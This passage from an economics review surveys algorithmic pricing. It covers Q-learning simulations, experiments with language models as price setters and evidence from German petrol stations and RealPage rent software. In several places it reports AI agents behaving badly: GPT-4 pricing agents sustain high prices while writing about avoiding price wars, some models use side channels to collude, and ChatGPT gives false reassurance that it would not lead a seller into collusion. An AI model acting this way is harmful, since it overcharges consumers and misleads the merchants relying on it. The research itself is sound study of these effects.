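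Regulation could also remove the fast firm's advantage. Brookings discusses stopping firms from basing prices on rivals' prices, or limiting how often they may change them, perhaps to once a week. A limit on frequency would also stop shops from responding quickly to changes in demand, and they might raise average prices to cover that risk. A marketplace could set similar limits itself, but Brown and MacKay find that one that cares mainly about sellers' profits would instead give some sellers faster software than others.

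Nobody has yet shown that coercion happens in practice. Gelman (2026), in *What's 'algorithmic coercion'*, reports that MacKay said the research did not look at which companies use it, though he thought it "quite possible" in several industries. The closest known case is the Federal Trade Commission's allegation, described by Schwartz (2026) in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms*, that Amazon used a secret tool named Project Nessie to predict whether other online shops would follow a price increase. In September 2024 a court refused to dismiss the claim. If the allegation is true, Amazon did raise its rivals' prices on its own, but it did so by finding rivals whose software would follow its increases, not by threatening to undercut them.

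### People designing their own rules

Small sellers, who seldom have a secret tool or a speed advantage, typically buy a repricing program and fill in its settings, often with advice from the vendor. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether that advice affects prices.

The experiment used results from 966 people recruited online in December 2025, who played in 483 fixed pairs. In each of 50 periods, one customer bought one item from the cheaper seller, with a coin toss if the prices were equal. Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10, and the item cost the sellers nothing. Competition would push the price down to 2, while a cartel would charge 10.

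Participants set these prices through programs, using a dashboard modelled on commercial tools. Each chose an opening price, one rule for when they were the cheaper seller and another for when they were not. A rule could, for example, match the rival's last price or undercut it by 1. The two programs then took turns to reprice, so neither was faster. Each pair played five such games, and participants could change their rules between games. Part of their pay depended on profit.

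The researchers varied the help that participants received. The last column of the table shows the results of playing each participant's rules from the first game against those of every participant who had no help.

| Help on the dashboard | Average price | Rise in price against opponents who had no help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | |
| Neutral chatbot | 3.52 | none detectable |
| Warning against price wars | 4.13 | +0.33 |
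| Warning and a chatbot that repeats it | 4.15 | +0.36 |
| Warning and three ready-made rules | 4.26 | +0.30 |
| Warning and one recommended rule | 5.28 | +0.63 |

The recommended rule was to start at 10 and then copy the rival's last price, which game theorists call tit-for-tat. Participants offered the rule could adopt it with one click, and 40% of their programs were tit-for-tat, compared with 8% among people who had no help. About a third of the people without help undercut their rivals. Higher opening prices explained much of the difference between the groups, because prices changed little once a game was under way.

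The last column shows that advice to one seller alone raised prices. The increases were smaller than in the main experiment, which suggests that much of the effect depends on both sellers getting the same advice, as they might if they used the same vendor. The size of these effects would not carry over to a real market, because the participants were not merchants, no third seller could undercut them, and the customer bought at any price. But the comparison between groups is sound, because the type of help was assigned at random.

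Hillenbrand and colleagues also let language models design the rules. Llama 3.3, an older model from Meta, reached lower prices than people without help. GLM-5, released by the Chinese company Zhipu AI in February 2026, reached higher prices than any human group when it could reason at length. It mostly chose tit-for-tat with a high opening price. Across a mixed pool of models, the average price was 3.55, close to that of unaided people, but it rose to 5.20 when both models in a pair could reason at length.

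The experiment is relevant to how courts deal with pricing software. The US Justice Department alleged that RealPage's rent-setting program passed on increases in full but softened decreases, and a settlement proposed in November 2025 would require the program to treat both alike. Hillenbrand and colleagues think this remedy may be too narrow. Tit-for-tat follows a rival's price cuts as readily as its increases, yet participants who were advised to use it still had the highest prices of any human group.

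## How learning algorithms and language models come to set high prices

In the experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, people chose the rules that their software followed, whereas learning software starts without rules and learns what to charge from the results. In simulated markets it often ends up charging far more than the competitive benchmark price, although nobody told it to cooperate with rivals. Economists have reproduced this result many times, but they disagree about what causes it and whether it would happen in a real market.

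### How Q-learning sets a price

Most of this research uses Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that Watkins proposed in a doctoral thesis in 1989. The program keeps a table in which each row is a state and each column is a price it could charge now. In the standard pricing version, a state is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last time. Each cell holds the program's estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that state.

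After each period the program corrects the one cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just earned + *δ* × highest estimate in the new state's row)

The learning rate *α* is the weight that new results get. The discount factor *δ* is how much next period's profit counts compared with today's.

The two headphone shops have both been charging 5 euros and earning 35 a week, and in one shop's table the estimated value of cutting to 4 is 680. One week the program tries the cut, sells 9 pairs instead of 7 and earns 36. In the row for the new state, where the shop has just charged 4 and its rival 5, the highest estimate is only 660, because the rival has usually cut its own price next. If *δ* is 0.95, the new result is worth 36 + 0.95 × 660 = 663. If *α* is 0.15, the estimate for the cut falls from 680 to about 677, even though the cut raised that week's profit.

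A program that always picked the price with the highest estimate would never test the other prices. Learning programs therefore sometimes charge a random price, which computer scientists call exploration. In most pricing studies, the chance of a random price starts at 100% and falls towards zero.

### The profit-gain index

To compare results across markets, economists measure how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

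profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 when the shops together earn as much as a single owner of both would. The headphone shops earn 32 each at the competitive price of 4 and 36 each at the monopoly price of 6. If both charge 5, they earn 35 each, so the profit gain is 0.75, although the price is only halfway between 4 and 6. Some researchers calculate the index from prices instead, which usually gives a lower number for the same outcome.

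### Two programs that learned to charge more

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the main evidence for the claim that pricing software can learn to collude on its own. Earlier simulations had also produced high prices, but this paper examined the strategies behind them.

Two Q-learning programs sold similar products that cost 1 to supply. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each program chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The programs set prices simultaneously, with no information about demand and no way to send each other messages. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and the speed at which exploration faded.

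The average profit gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on the combination. In the middle of the range, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or 97 years if they repriced every hour and eight years if they did so every five minutes. Prices started to rise well before the programs settled.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues let the programs settle and then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both prices climbed back over the next five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, the second program dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the first cut. In more than 95% of runs, the program that cut first lost profit over the long term, typically 3 to 4%.

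Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by punishing anyone who undercuts them. Two further tests seemed to confirm that the programs were colluding. Programs that gave future profits little weight reached a profit gain of only 16%, and programs with no memory of past prices had a similarly low gain. Because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 available, a gain of up to 12% could come from rounding alone.

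### Is punishment really the reason?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the same market, trained 1,024 pairs of programs and then switched learning off to examine the finished tables. High prices and the response to a price cut both appeared again. The average price was two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, which corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.87 if both sellers charge it.

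Then they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period. A price rise helps the rival, so a rule meant to deter undercutting would be unlikely to respond with a cut. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price anyway, and both prices later returned to their previous levels. Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing earlier.

The tables explain this result. In nine out of ten pairs, the two tables led back to the same prices from all 225 states, so prices would return after any disturbance, whatever its cause. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers went back to their starting prices 70% of the time, though they took almost three times as long.

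Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable plan against each program's finished table. A single price cut followed by a return to the old behaviour lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original study. But the best plan, which could keep changing the price for as long as that was profitable, earned 17.5% more on average than the program was earning. The programs had not found these plans because they had almost stopped exploring by the time prices settled.

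This contradicts the earlier finding that in about half of the runs both programs were making the best possible reply to each other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 2020 calculation checked only single price changes, not lasting plans. Their training procedure also differed from the original, so they retrained five pairs of programs with the original stopping rule. The best plan still earned 10.4% more. Five pairs is a small sample, but the result makes it unlikely that the training procedure explains the whole difference.

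Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. After a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which they thought would be odd if the system were simply drifting back to rest. But a table can contain any price as the response to a disturbance, so a further fall doesn't show that it works as a punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply to other critics, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintained that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion, but it came before the 2026 tests.

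The finding of high prices is therefore better supported than the original explanation for it. This matters for enforcement because an investigator might find no threat in a pricing program even though customers were overpaying.

### High prices with no threats at all

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, analyzes a theoretical market with two sellers. One seller uses a "no-regret" program, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best single fixed price would have earned. The other seller then looks for a profitable way to price against it. The paper proves that prices end up far above the competitive level, even if the second seller ignores its rival's prices. Quanta Magazine brought the result to a wide audience in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025).

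A small example shows how a learning program can come to set a high price. Two sellers, A and B, offer identical items that cost them nothing. Each day a customer buys the cheaper one, paying up to 10 euros. Prices are in whole euros, so competition would push them down to 1. Suppose B tosses a coin every day and charges either 10 or 5, whatever A does. A's program learns that it sells every day at a price of 4, earning 4 a day, and about half the days at a price of 9, earning 4.50 a day on average, so it settles on 9. B then sells only on the days it charges 5 and earns 2.50 a day on average, compared with 0.50 if both charged 1 and split the sales. The customer pays 7 on average.

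Neither seller punishes the other. B could earn more for a while by charging 8 every day, but A's program would then learn to charge 7, so B does better with its coin. Like the slow shop in Brown and MacKay's model, B keeps prices up because it can predict how its rival will react. The example requires B to stick to its pattern long enough for A's program to learn it.

### Why timing and information matter

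Q-learning programs with no memory of past prices can also reach high prices, but only if they update their prices at the same time. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, explain this using two programs that can each charge only a high or a low price.

While both programs charge the high price, they earn good profits and their estimates of its profit rise. Eventually one tries the low price at random and earns more, and soon both are charging it. Profits are now poor, so both programs' estimates for the low price fall until the high price has the higher estimate again. If the programs reprice at the same moment, they can switch back to the high price together, and the cycle repeats. If they reprice at different moments, the first to switch loses its customers to the rival still charging the low price, and it goes back to the low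 price before the rival has switched.

In the simulations with 20 possible prices, memoryless programs that repriced independently came close to the competitive outcome. The older studies mostly assumed that programs reprice simultaneously, but online shops have no particular reason to do so.

High prices are harder to disrupt when the programs remember prices. Profits stayed high when each program could see its rival's current price, even if the two never changed prices at the same time. But when each saw only its rival's average price since its own last change, profits were barely better than those of programs charging random prices. The researchers ran only ten simulations for each setting, but the gap was wide. They suggest that online marketplaces could publish average prices over time instead of letting sellers' software read current prices. They also warn against rules such as Western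 Australia's, which since 2001 has required petrol stations to change their prices at the same time once a day.

### Language models as price setters

A shop cannot wait years for its software to learn, but a language model needs no training in the shop's own market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) therefore tested whether language models would also reach high prices, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They have updated the paper several times, most recently in August 2026.

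The researchers used almost the same market as Calvano and colleagues, with two sellers for 300 periods. In each period, a separate copy of the language model set each seller's price. Each copy received the product's cost, the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself the period before. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or revealing that the competitor was also a computer. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4 for the main experiment because, of five models they tried, it was the only one that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor.

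They compared two versions of the prompt, the model's written instructions. Both told the model to explore different strategies. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other allowed risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The table shows results for the last 50 periods of 21 runs of each version, along with two later tests.

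| Model and prompt | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 0 |
| GPT-4, prompt mentions that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, same prompt, told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4, prompt repeats the profit goal | higher, sometimes above monopoly | close to 1 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt repeats the profit goal | 1.79 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 1 |

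When asked, GPT-4 agreed under either prompt that lower prices increase sales volume, so the sentence about lower prices gave it no new information. The wording seems to have changed which strategies it pursued. Telling it to prefer earlier profit should make a patient strategy less attractive, but this had almost no effect.

Fish and colleagues ran the GPT-5.2 test in February 2026, two months after OpenAI released the model. GPT-5.2 still charged far more than the competitive price but earned less than GPT-4 had with the same prompt, so the newer model was not simply better at colluding. If both sellers had charged 1.79, the profit gain would have been 0.89, so in some runs the two prices were probably far apart or too high.

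### What the models wrote about price wars

GPT-4's plans mentioned a price war in 239 sentences, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match what determines its choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the plans affected prices. They restarted runs from earlier points, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war and erased its other notes. The next price was about 0.04 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Erasing the notes can't explain these opposite effects, because the researchers erased them in both cases.

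Consistent with this, each model tended to raise or lower its price after its rival did, and more so with the prompt that led to higher profits. These reactions were modest, though, and Fish and colleagues did not calculate the most profitable strategy against a model, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did for Q-learning. It is therefore unclear whether the models reacted strongly enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

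When the two sellers used different prompts, both charged more than the competitive price, but the seller whose prompt mentioned lower prices undercut the other and earned more. A merchant who noticed this would have a reason to switch to that prompt. If both sellers used it, prices would fall towards 1.69, which is still 15% above the competitive level.

Two other 2026 experiments show that agents' behavior depends on their surroundings. In a test by the company Andon Labs, described by Fish and colleagues, models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (Tadigotla, 2026) cites work by Bichler and others in which the design of the interface between agents and the market altered price competition. Results also differed between models in Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment, so any single figure for "AI collusion" is unreliable.

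### Would it happen in a real market?

Critics of the Q-learning simulations argue that real markets are more complicated. Calvano and colleagues tested many of these complications by starting from two identical sellers and changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost is a quarter of the other's | 71% |
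| Demand varies at random, mildly | 80% |
| Demand varies at random, more strongly | 70% |
| A rival enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

Every change lowers profits, but none restores competition. With more exploration, the figure for three sellers rises again to about 75%. A real shop may have four rivals, fluctuating demand and hundreds of possible prices all at once, and the table doesn't show how these effects combine.

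The figure for 100 prices may also be too high. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made the price grid finer but kept the training time fixed, prices fell to about a quarter of the way from competitive to monopoly, with a profit gain of roughly 0.37. Longer training might raise the profit gain, but a shop lacks the time for it.

Developers often train programs in a simulated market first, which would shorten the learning, but the results don't transfer well. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs from different runs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time because the programs were still learning. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off, prices fell most of the way to the competitive level and stayed there. Relearning took tens of thousands of periods, which would mean months of bad prices for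 a shop that reprices every five minutes.

Rivals are also unlikely to choose the same settings. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, found that when two programs learned in different ways, it was hard for both to earn more than the competitive profit. They restored high prices with a more elaborate program that also models its rival's behaviour. Firms could instead agree on settings or buy the same trained program, but the paper cites a Federal Trade Commission brief arguing that existing competition law covers both.

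According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learning programs do not collude if they explore enough by trying random prices. But firms have an incentive to stop exploring because random prices cost them money. The survey also finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices, which is probably the strongest reason not to treat these simulations as forecasts.

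Language models avoid several of these problems. They reached high prices within 300 periods, or less than two weeks of hourly repricing. Prices also stayed high when demand was random, when products differed in quality and when sellers used different prompts. A merchant could cause this by accident with an ordinary instruction to maximise profit. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no, so a careful merchant who asked might be falsely reassured.

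The language-model result is therefore more relevant to real shops, though there is less evidence for it. All of the pricing runs had two sellers, and nobody undercut the models on purpose. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations a third seller could enter, but it came and went at random rather than in response to high prices. An online marketplace would put much more pressure on prices than any of these experiments did, though a town with two petrol stations would not.

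## What happened to margins in industries that adopted pricing software

Economists have enough data from before and after adoption to closely study two industries, petrol stations in Germany and rental flats in the United States. In both, sellers charged more where neighbouring sellers also used the software. In the United States, the software also lowered rents during a recession.

### Spotting the petrol stations that bought software

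Since August 2013, every German petrol station has had to report each price change immediately to a government office, which passes the prices on to websites, phone apps and car navigation systems. This record covers every station but doesn't show which ones use pricing software. Clark and Ershov, with Stephanie Assad and Lei Xu, therefore inferred adoption from the prices themselves in the study they published in 2024. They looked for abrupt changes in four habits:

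- how many times a day the station changed its price;
- how quickly it reacted when a rival changed its price;
- how strongly it reacted to jumps in the price of crude oil;
- how strongly it reacted to changes in the local weather.

For each habit at each station, they found the week when a change in behaviour best fitted the data. A station counted as an adopter if these weeks fell within four weeks of each other for at least two habits. For example, a station would count if it began changing its price nine times a day instead of four in mid-June 2017 and began reacting to rain in early July.

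The method classified about 20% of stations as adopters, and most of them changed their pricing habits in the summer of 2017, when vendors began to sell the software widely in Germany. That timing suggests the method is detecting software, although it would also pick up a station whose new manager took more interest in prices. It might also mislabel a station that changed its habits only to keep up with a rival that had adopted the software. The 2020 working paper found many two-station markets in which only one station had changed its habits, so such mislabelling is probably limited.

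### Separating the software from the kind of station that buys it

A station might buy software because its margins are slipping or because it has an unusually capable manager, so simply comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading.

The researchers got round this by using the decisions of brand headquarters. A brand such as Aral or Shell can subsidise the software and train its stations to use it, as brands did earlier with electronic payments. If a station adopts the software because its head office promotes it, the decision has little to do with local conditions. Head offices don't publish these decisions either, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy.

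Measured this way, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but the effect varied widely between local markets, which the study defined by postcode.

| Local market | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| No other station in the postcode | none detectable |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | none detectable |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | almost +40% |

This pattern is better evidence than the average that competition weakened. Software that only predicted demand or wholesale costs better should also help a station with no rivals, as should most other changes a head office might make when it introduces the software. In the 2021 draft, the highest prices at stations without rivals even fell. But a postcode is a rough guide to which stations compete, since a station alone in its postcode may have a rival just across the boundary.

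The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern, and people quote different numbers because they use different versions of the study. The September 2020 working paper by Clark and Ershov found an average of 9%, and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted. The January 2021 draft kept the 9% but raised the 28% to 38%. Both versions identified adopters by three habits instead of four and put their share at about 30% of stations, so the average depends on which stations count as adopters.

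The size of the estimate also depends on the source of variation. As a check, the researchers replaced the brands' decisions with the local availability of fast internet, which the software needs. The estimates had the same sign, but in the 2020 version they were five times as large.

### A year's delay

In both drafts, margins started to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted. The researchers took this as a sign that the programs had to learn to avoid price competition, because better forecasts should have raised margins sooner. But the same delay could occur if managers learned to trust the software over its first year. Most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the researchers could observe only about six months of higher margins in the typical market.

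According to Clark and Ershov, once both stations in a two-station market had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to respond to the other's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but not more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

In the simulations by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, programs cut their prices even after a rival had raised its own, which made the cuts look less like punishment. The petrol stations' one-sided response looks more like a deterrent, but a simple rule to match any lower price would also produce it, without any learning. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand.

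Germany has since tried the opposite, slowing price increases. From 1 April 2026, new rules cut the number of price spikes at a typical station from seven or eight a day to one, at noon. DICE's *12 O'Clock Fuel Rule* (2026), which summarises a study by economists in Düsseldorf and Mannheim, reports that petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre, compared with an average effect of 0.8 cents from software in the 2021 draft.

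The comparison covers only a two-week period before and after the change, during turmoil in oil markets from the conflict with Iran. Petrol prices were slow to follow costs, so part of the rise may be stations catching up. Even so, the result is a warning for anyone who wants to limit how often software can change prices, because a rule that restricts only increases and puts them all at the same hour makes it easy for stations to raise prices together.

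### Software that recommends rents

Large American landlords usually hire management companies to run their buildings, and many of these companies use software that recommends a rent for each type of flat and length of lease. Managers reportedly accept 80 to 90% of the recommendations. The two main programs, RealPage's YieldStar and Rainmaker's LRO, had separate owners until RealPage bought LRO in December 2017.

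RealPage has said that its software uses pooled, anonymised rent data to estimate the elasticity of demand, the percentage of customers a seller loses when it raises its price by 1%. The recommended rent depends heavily on whether the program uses the elasticity for one building or for several. A building that raises its rent alone loses tenants to the building next door, but fewer tenants leave if both buildings raise their rents.

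Suppose a flat costs a landlord $1,200 a month to let and the elasticity of demand for the building is 4. The most profitable rent is the cost multiplied by 4/3, or $1,600. If RealPage's program treats all its users as one landlord, and the elasticity for the group is 3.8, the most profitable rent is $1,629. Nobody outside RealPage can see which elasticity the program uses, so economists have to infer it from rents and vacancies.

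Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, used conference surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out which companies had adopted pricing software, and when. They matched the companies to 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2019. By the end of 2019, a quarter of the buildings and a third of the flats used the software, including those of all of the 20 largest management companies.

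### Better forecasts or joint pricing?

Software could change rents by detecting changes in demand sooner, or by setting rents as if all its users were one landlord. For each case, Calder-Wang and Kim describe how users should compare with nearby landlords who don't use the software.

| | Users' rents | Users' occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Better forecasts, recession | lower | higher |
| Better forecasts, boom | higher | lower |
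| Joint pricing, at any time | higher | lower |

In a boom, better forecasts and greater market power would both raise rents, so only a recession can show whether the software improves forecasts. The software did make rents follow the market more closely. In 2009, landlords who used it charged about 3.8% less than comparable landlords who did not. In 2015 and 2016 they charged about 2.5% more, and their occupancy was about 0.7 percentage points lower.

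There is less evidence that the software filled empty flats in the recession. The estimated gain in occupancy in 2009 was under half a percentage point and statistically significant in only one of three methods. The method that best accounts for landlords' reasons for adopting the software uses how common it was in the other cities where a company operated. That method showed no gain in occupancy, but it also put users' rents 16% lower in 2009, which is hard to believe.

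Calder-Wang and Kim looked for joint pricing by comparing neighbourhoods, and found that rents rose and occupancy fell as more neighbours adopted the same software. If software only improved forecasts, rents and occupancy should move in the same direction. In a boom, for instance, fewer landlords would let flats too cheaply, so users could charge more and still fill their buildings. A rise in YieldStar's share of buildings in a small neighbourhood from zero to 100% was associated with about 4% higher rents and 4 percentage points lower occupancy among its users. For LRO, the figures were about 7% and 5.6 points. Users' rents and occupancy showed no clear link to the share of buildings using the other program.

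Costs that differ between neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, and YieldStar's effect on rents was not statistically significant over larger areas. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore ran a more formal test in ten cities:

1. They estimated how renters choose between buildings, using rents, occupancy and household characteristics.
2. They calculated the margin each landlord would choose when pricing alone, and the margin when pricing jointly with other users of the same program.
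3. They subtracted each margin from the actual rent, which gave two estimates of the landlord's costs.
4. They checked which estimate was less related to things that should affect competition but not costs, such as how many similar buildings were nearby.

Between 2009 and 2017, joint pricing among users of the same program fitted the data better than competition did, for both YieldStar and LRO. There was no significant evidence of joint pricing between users of the two programs. After the merger, the test could not distinguish full joint pricing from competition, perhaps because RealPage kept running the programs separately.

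### Why $25 and not $70

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added $24.90 a month, or 1.4%, to the average user's rent in 2019. If RealPage had priced for all its customers as one group, the increase would have been $53. They put the total increase at $1.5 billion a year for 4.2 million flats, although $24.90 a month for that many flats comes to about $1.25 billion.

A rough calculation shows why the effect is modest. At the estimated elasticity of 3.26, a landlord earns a margin of about $550 a month on a flat. Of every 100 tenants who leave because of a rent increase, 79 go to homes outside the data, which are mostly in smaller buildings. Of the other 21, perhaps three or four move to a building that uses the same program. With joint pricing, the group therefore keeps the $550 margin on those three or four tenants, which averages about $19 a month for each of the 100 who leave.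 The full model gives a slightly larger figure, probably because the program's users tend to own similar buildings.

The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the US president, reached a much higher figure. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates a cost of $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. CEA calls the total a lower bound because other landlords can also charge more when software users raise their rents.

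The figure is not independent evidence of joint pricing, because the CEA assumed that landlords were coordinating and calculated what this would cost. It based that assumption partly on an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work. The method appendix, CEA (2024), took two elasticities from that version, 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all buildings together, and assumed that a group's elasticity falls linearly from the first to the second as more landlords use the program.

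If a fifth of a city's flats use one program, this gives the group an elasticity of about 4.2 and rents about 3.7% higher than if each landlord priced alone. Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised the elasticities to 3.26 and 1.30. Under the same straight-line assumption, these would raise the effect to over 6%, so the revision can't explain why their own estimate is lower. The straight line probably accounts for most of the gap, because it gives a small group of landlords much more power over rents than the estimates of renters' choices imply, so their $25 estimate is the better figure.

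### Other explanations for higher rents

Landlords can't add flats when demand rises, and a landlord who lets a flat today gives up the chance to let it for more next month. An article published by PYMNTS, a business news site, draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol to argue that landlords can therefore profit from keeping some flats empty even if they don't coordinate with each other, and that good software might recommend it.

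This could explain why users have more vacancies than other landlords, but it is less clear why vacancies would rise with the number of neighbours on the same program. Calder-Wang and Kim leave such waiting out of their model. They argue that a few days' vacancy matters little compared with a lease of a year or more, though they accept that letting a flat now makes it unavailable if demand picks up next month.

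The same work suggests why the $25 is small. When most buildings are nearly full, a landlord has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival. The buildings therefore compete less than they seem to, so coordination raises rents by less.

Shared data could also change rents without joint pricing. A landlord who learns from pooled data that demand is strong will charge more even when maximising only its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), begins to separate the two effects. It works out which costs could justify the observed rents, whatever landlords knew about the market. Rents that no reasonable cost could justify would need another explanation, such as a threat of retaliation. The $25 estimate comes from comparing only two kinds of behaviour, so it may include some of the effect of shared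 data.

### How the RealPage cases ended

Renters began suing RealPage and its customers in 2022, alleging that landlords had used the software to fix rents. The US Justice Department and eight states followed with their own suit in August 2024. Competitors who agree on prices normally break American law whatever the effect on customers, but the court in the renters' case applied the "rule of reason", under which the effect on competition matters.

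*Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the court's reasons. Landlords had started using the software at different times, had not communicated directly and had not left every decision to it, and nobody had punished landlords who rejected its recommendations. The court also thought the technology was too new for its use to be treated as an ordinary cartel. Plaintiffs have to show harm under this rule, so estimates like Calder-Wang and Kim's become important evidence.

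The renters' case ended in settlements, so the court never weighed that evidence in a verdict. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported on 3 November that a federal court had approved nearly $360 million for renters. The settling companies deny wrongdoing but have agreed to change their practices, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025.

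The payment works out at about $86 for each of the 4.2 million flats, before legal fees. If joint pricing cost $25 a month, the payment covers less than four months of the seven years. A settlement reflects each side's chances in court as much as the harm, so the amount is weak evidence of what rents would have been without the software.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, but several states are still pursuing their own claims. RealPage has argued that its federal settlement leaves these claims without a purpose, and the states have asked a North Carolina court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Some landlords have agreed to pay, including LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, which will pay nine states $7 million in penalties, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor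 Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

### Thinner evidence from other industries

Lawsuits over pricing software have spread faster than studies of its effect on prices. Fisher (2025) lists cases over hotel-pricing software, the rent software of RealPage's competitor Yardi, and MultiPlan, whose software recommends how much health insurers should reimburse. The MultiPlan plaintiffs say the software made prices too low, because the companies sharing it were buyers. Decarolis and Rovigatti, cited in Clark and Ershov's drafts, found a similar effect in online advertising. Advertisers paid less when they bid through the same intermediary, at the expense of the platform selling the space.

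Brown and MacKay's simulation of five shops is the most detailed estimate for online retail. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a study by Musolff that linked repricing tools to price increases in e-commerce. These tools mostly follow fixed rules and do not learn, so the findings are weak evidence about AI pricing.

Software seems most likely to improve the use of capacity in hotels and airlines, since an empty room or seat cannot be sold the next day. American Airlines credited its seat-allocation models with large gains, but this was the company's own estimate, and it measured revenue, not margins. British hotel rates have kept pace with the prices of other services, which suggests no large, lasting rise in margins, but this comparison uses averages and lacks data on which hotels use software.

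### Comparing the estimates

| Industry | Period | Method | Effect on margin or price | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German petrol | 2016–2018 | Changes in pricing habits, with brands' decisions used to isolate cause | Margins +15% on average, almost +40% where all local stations adopted | Mislabelled adopters; other changes by brands |
| US flats in recession | 2009 | Users compared with similar landlords | Rents −3.8% | Better forecasts; unmeasured differences between landlords |
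| US flats in recovery | 2015–2016 | Same | Rents about +2.5% | Better forecasts of strong demand |
| US flats, joint pricing only | 2019 | Model of renters' choices and test of landlords' behaviour | Rents +$25 a month (1.4%) | Shared information; limited capacity; errors in the model |
| US flats, CEA estimate | 2023 | Calculation that assumes joint pricing | Rents +$70 a month (4%) | Same, plus the straight-line assumption |
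| US online allergy medicine | 2018–2019 | Simulation by Brown and MacKay | Prices and markups +5.2% | Customers who don't shop around; effect assumed by the model |

The estimates differ partly because some are percentages of price and others are percentages of margin. Joint pricing raised rents by 1.4%, an increase equal to about 5% of the landlord's estimated margin. The average petrol station's margin of 8 to 9 cents a litre rose by 15%, or about 1.3 cents, which is 1% of a pump price of €1.35. The 2021 draft found that the pump price rose by 4 cents, or about 3%, where both stations in a two-station market adopted the software.

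The margin gain also depends on how many of the customers who leave one seller go to another that uses the software. When both petrol stations in a small town use it, a driver who leaves one usually ends up at the other. Most renters who leave a large building that uses it find a flat somewhere that doesn't. The margin gain should therefore be larger for petrol, and it is.

Economic conditions explain why the same rental software was associated with lower rents in 2009 and higher rents in 2015. A study covering only a boom would overstate the software's lasting effect on rents, and one covering only a recession might conclude that the software helps tenants.

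In Brown and MacKay's model, a single fast seller is enough to raise everyone's prices, but German margins did not rise detectably when only some local stations adopted the software. German stations without software may already have been repricing several times a day, which would leave adopters with little speed advantage. If so, both results could hold, and a lone adopter would affect prices more where rivals still change theirs weekly.

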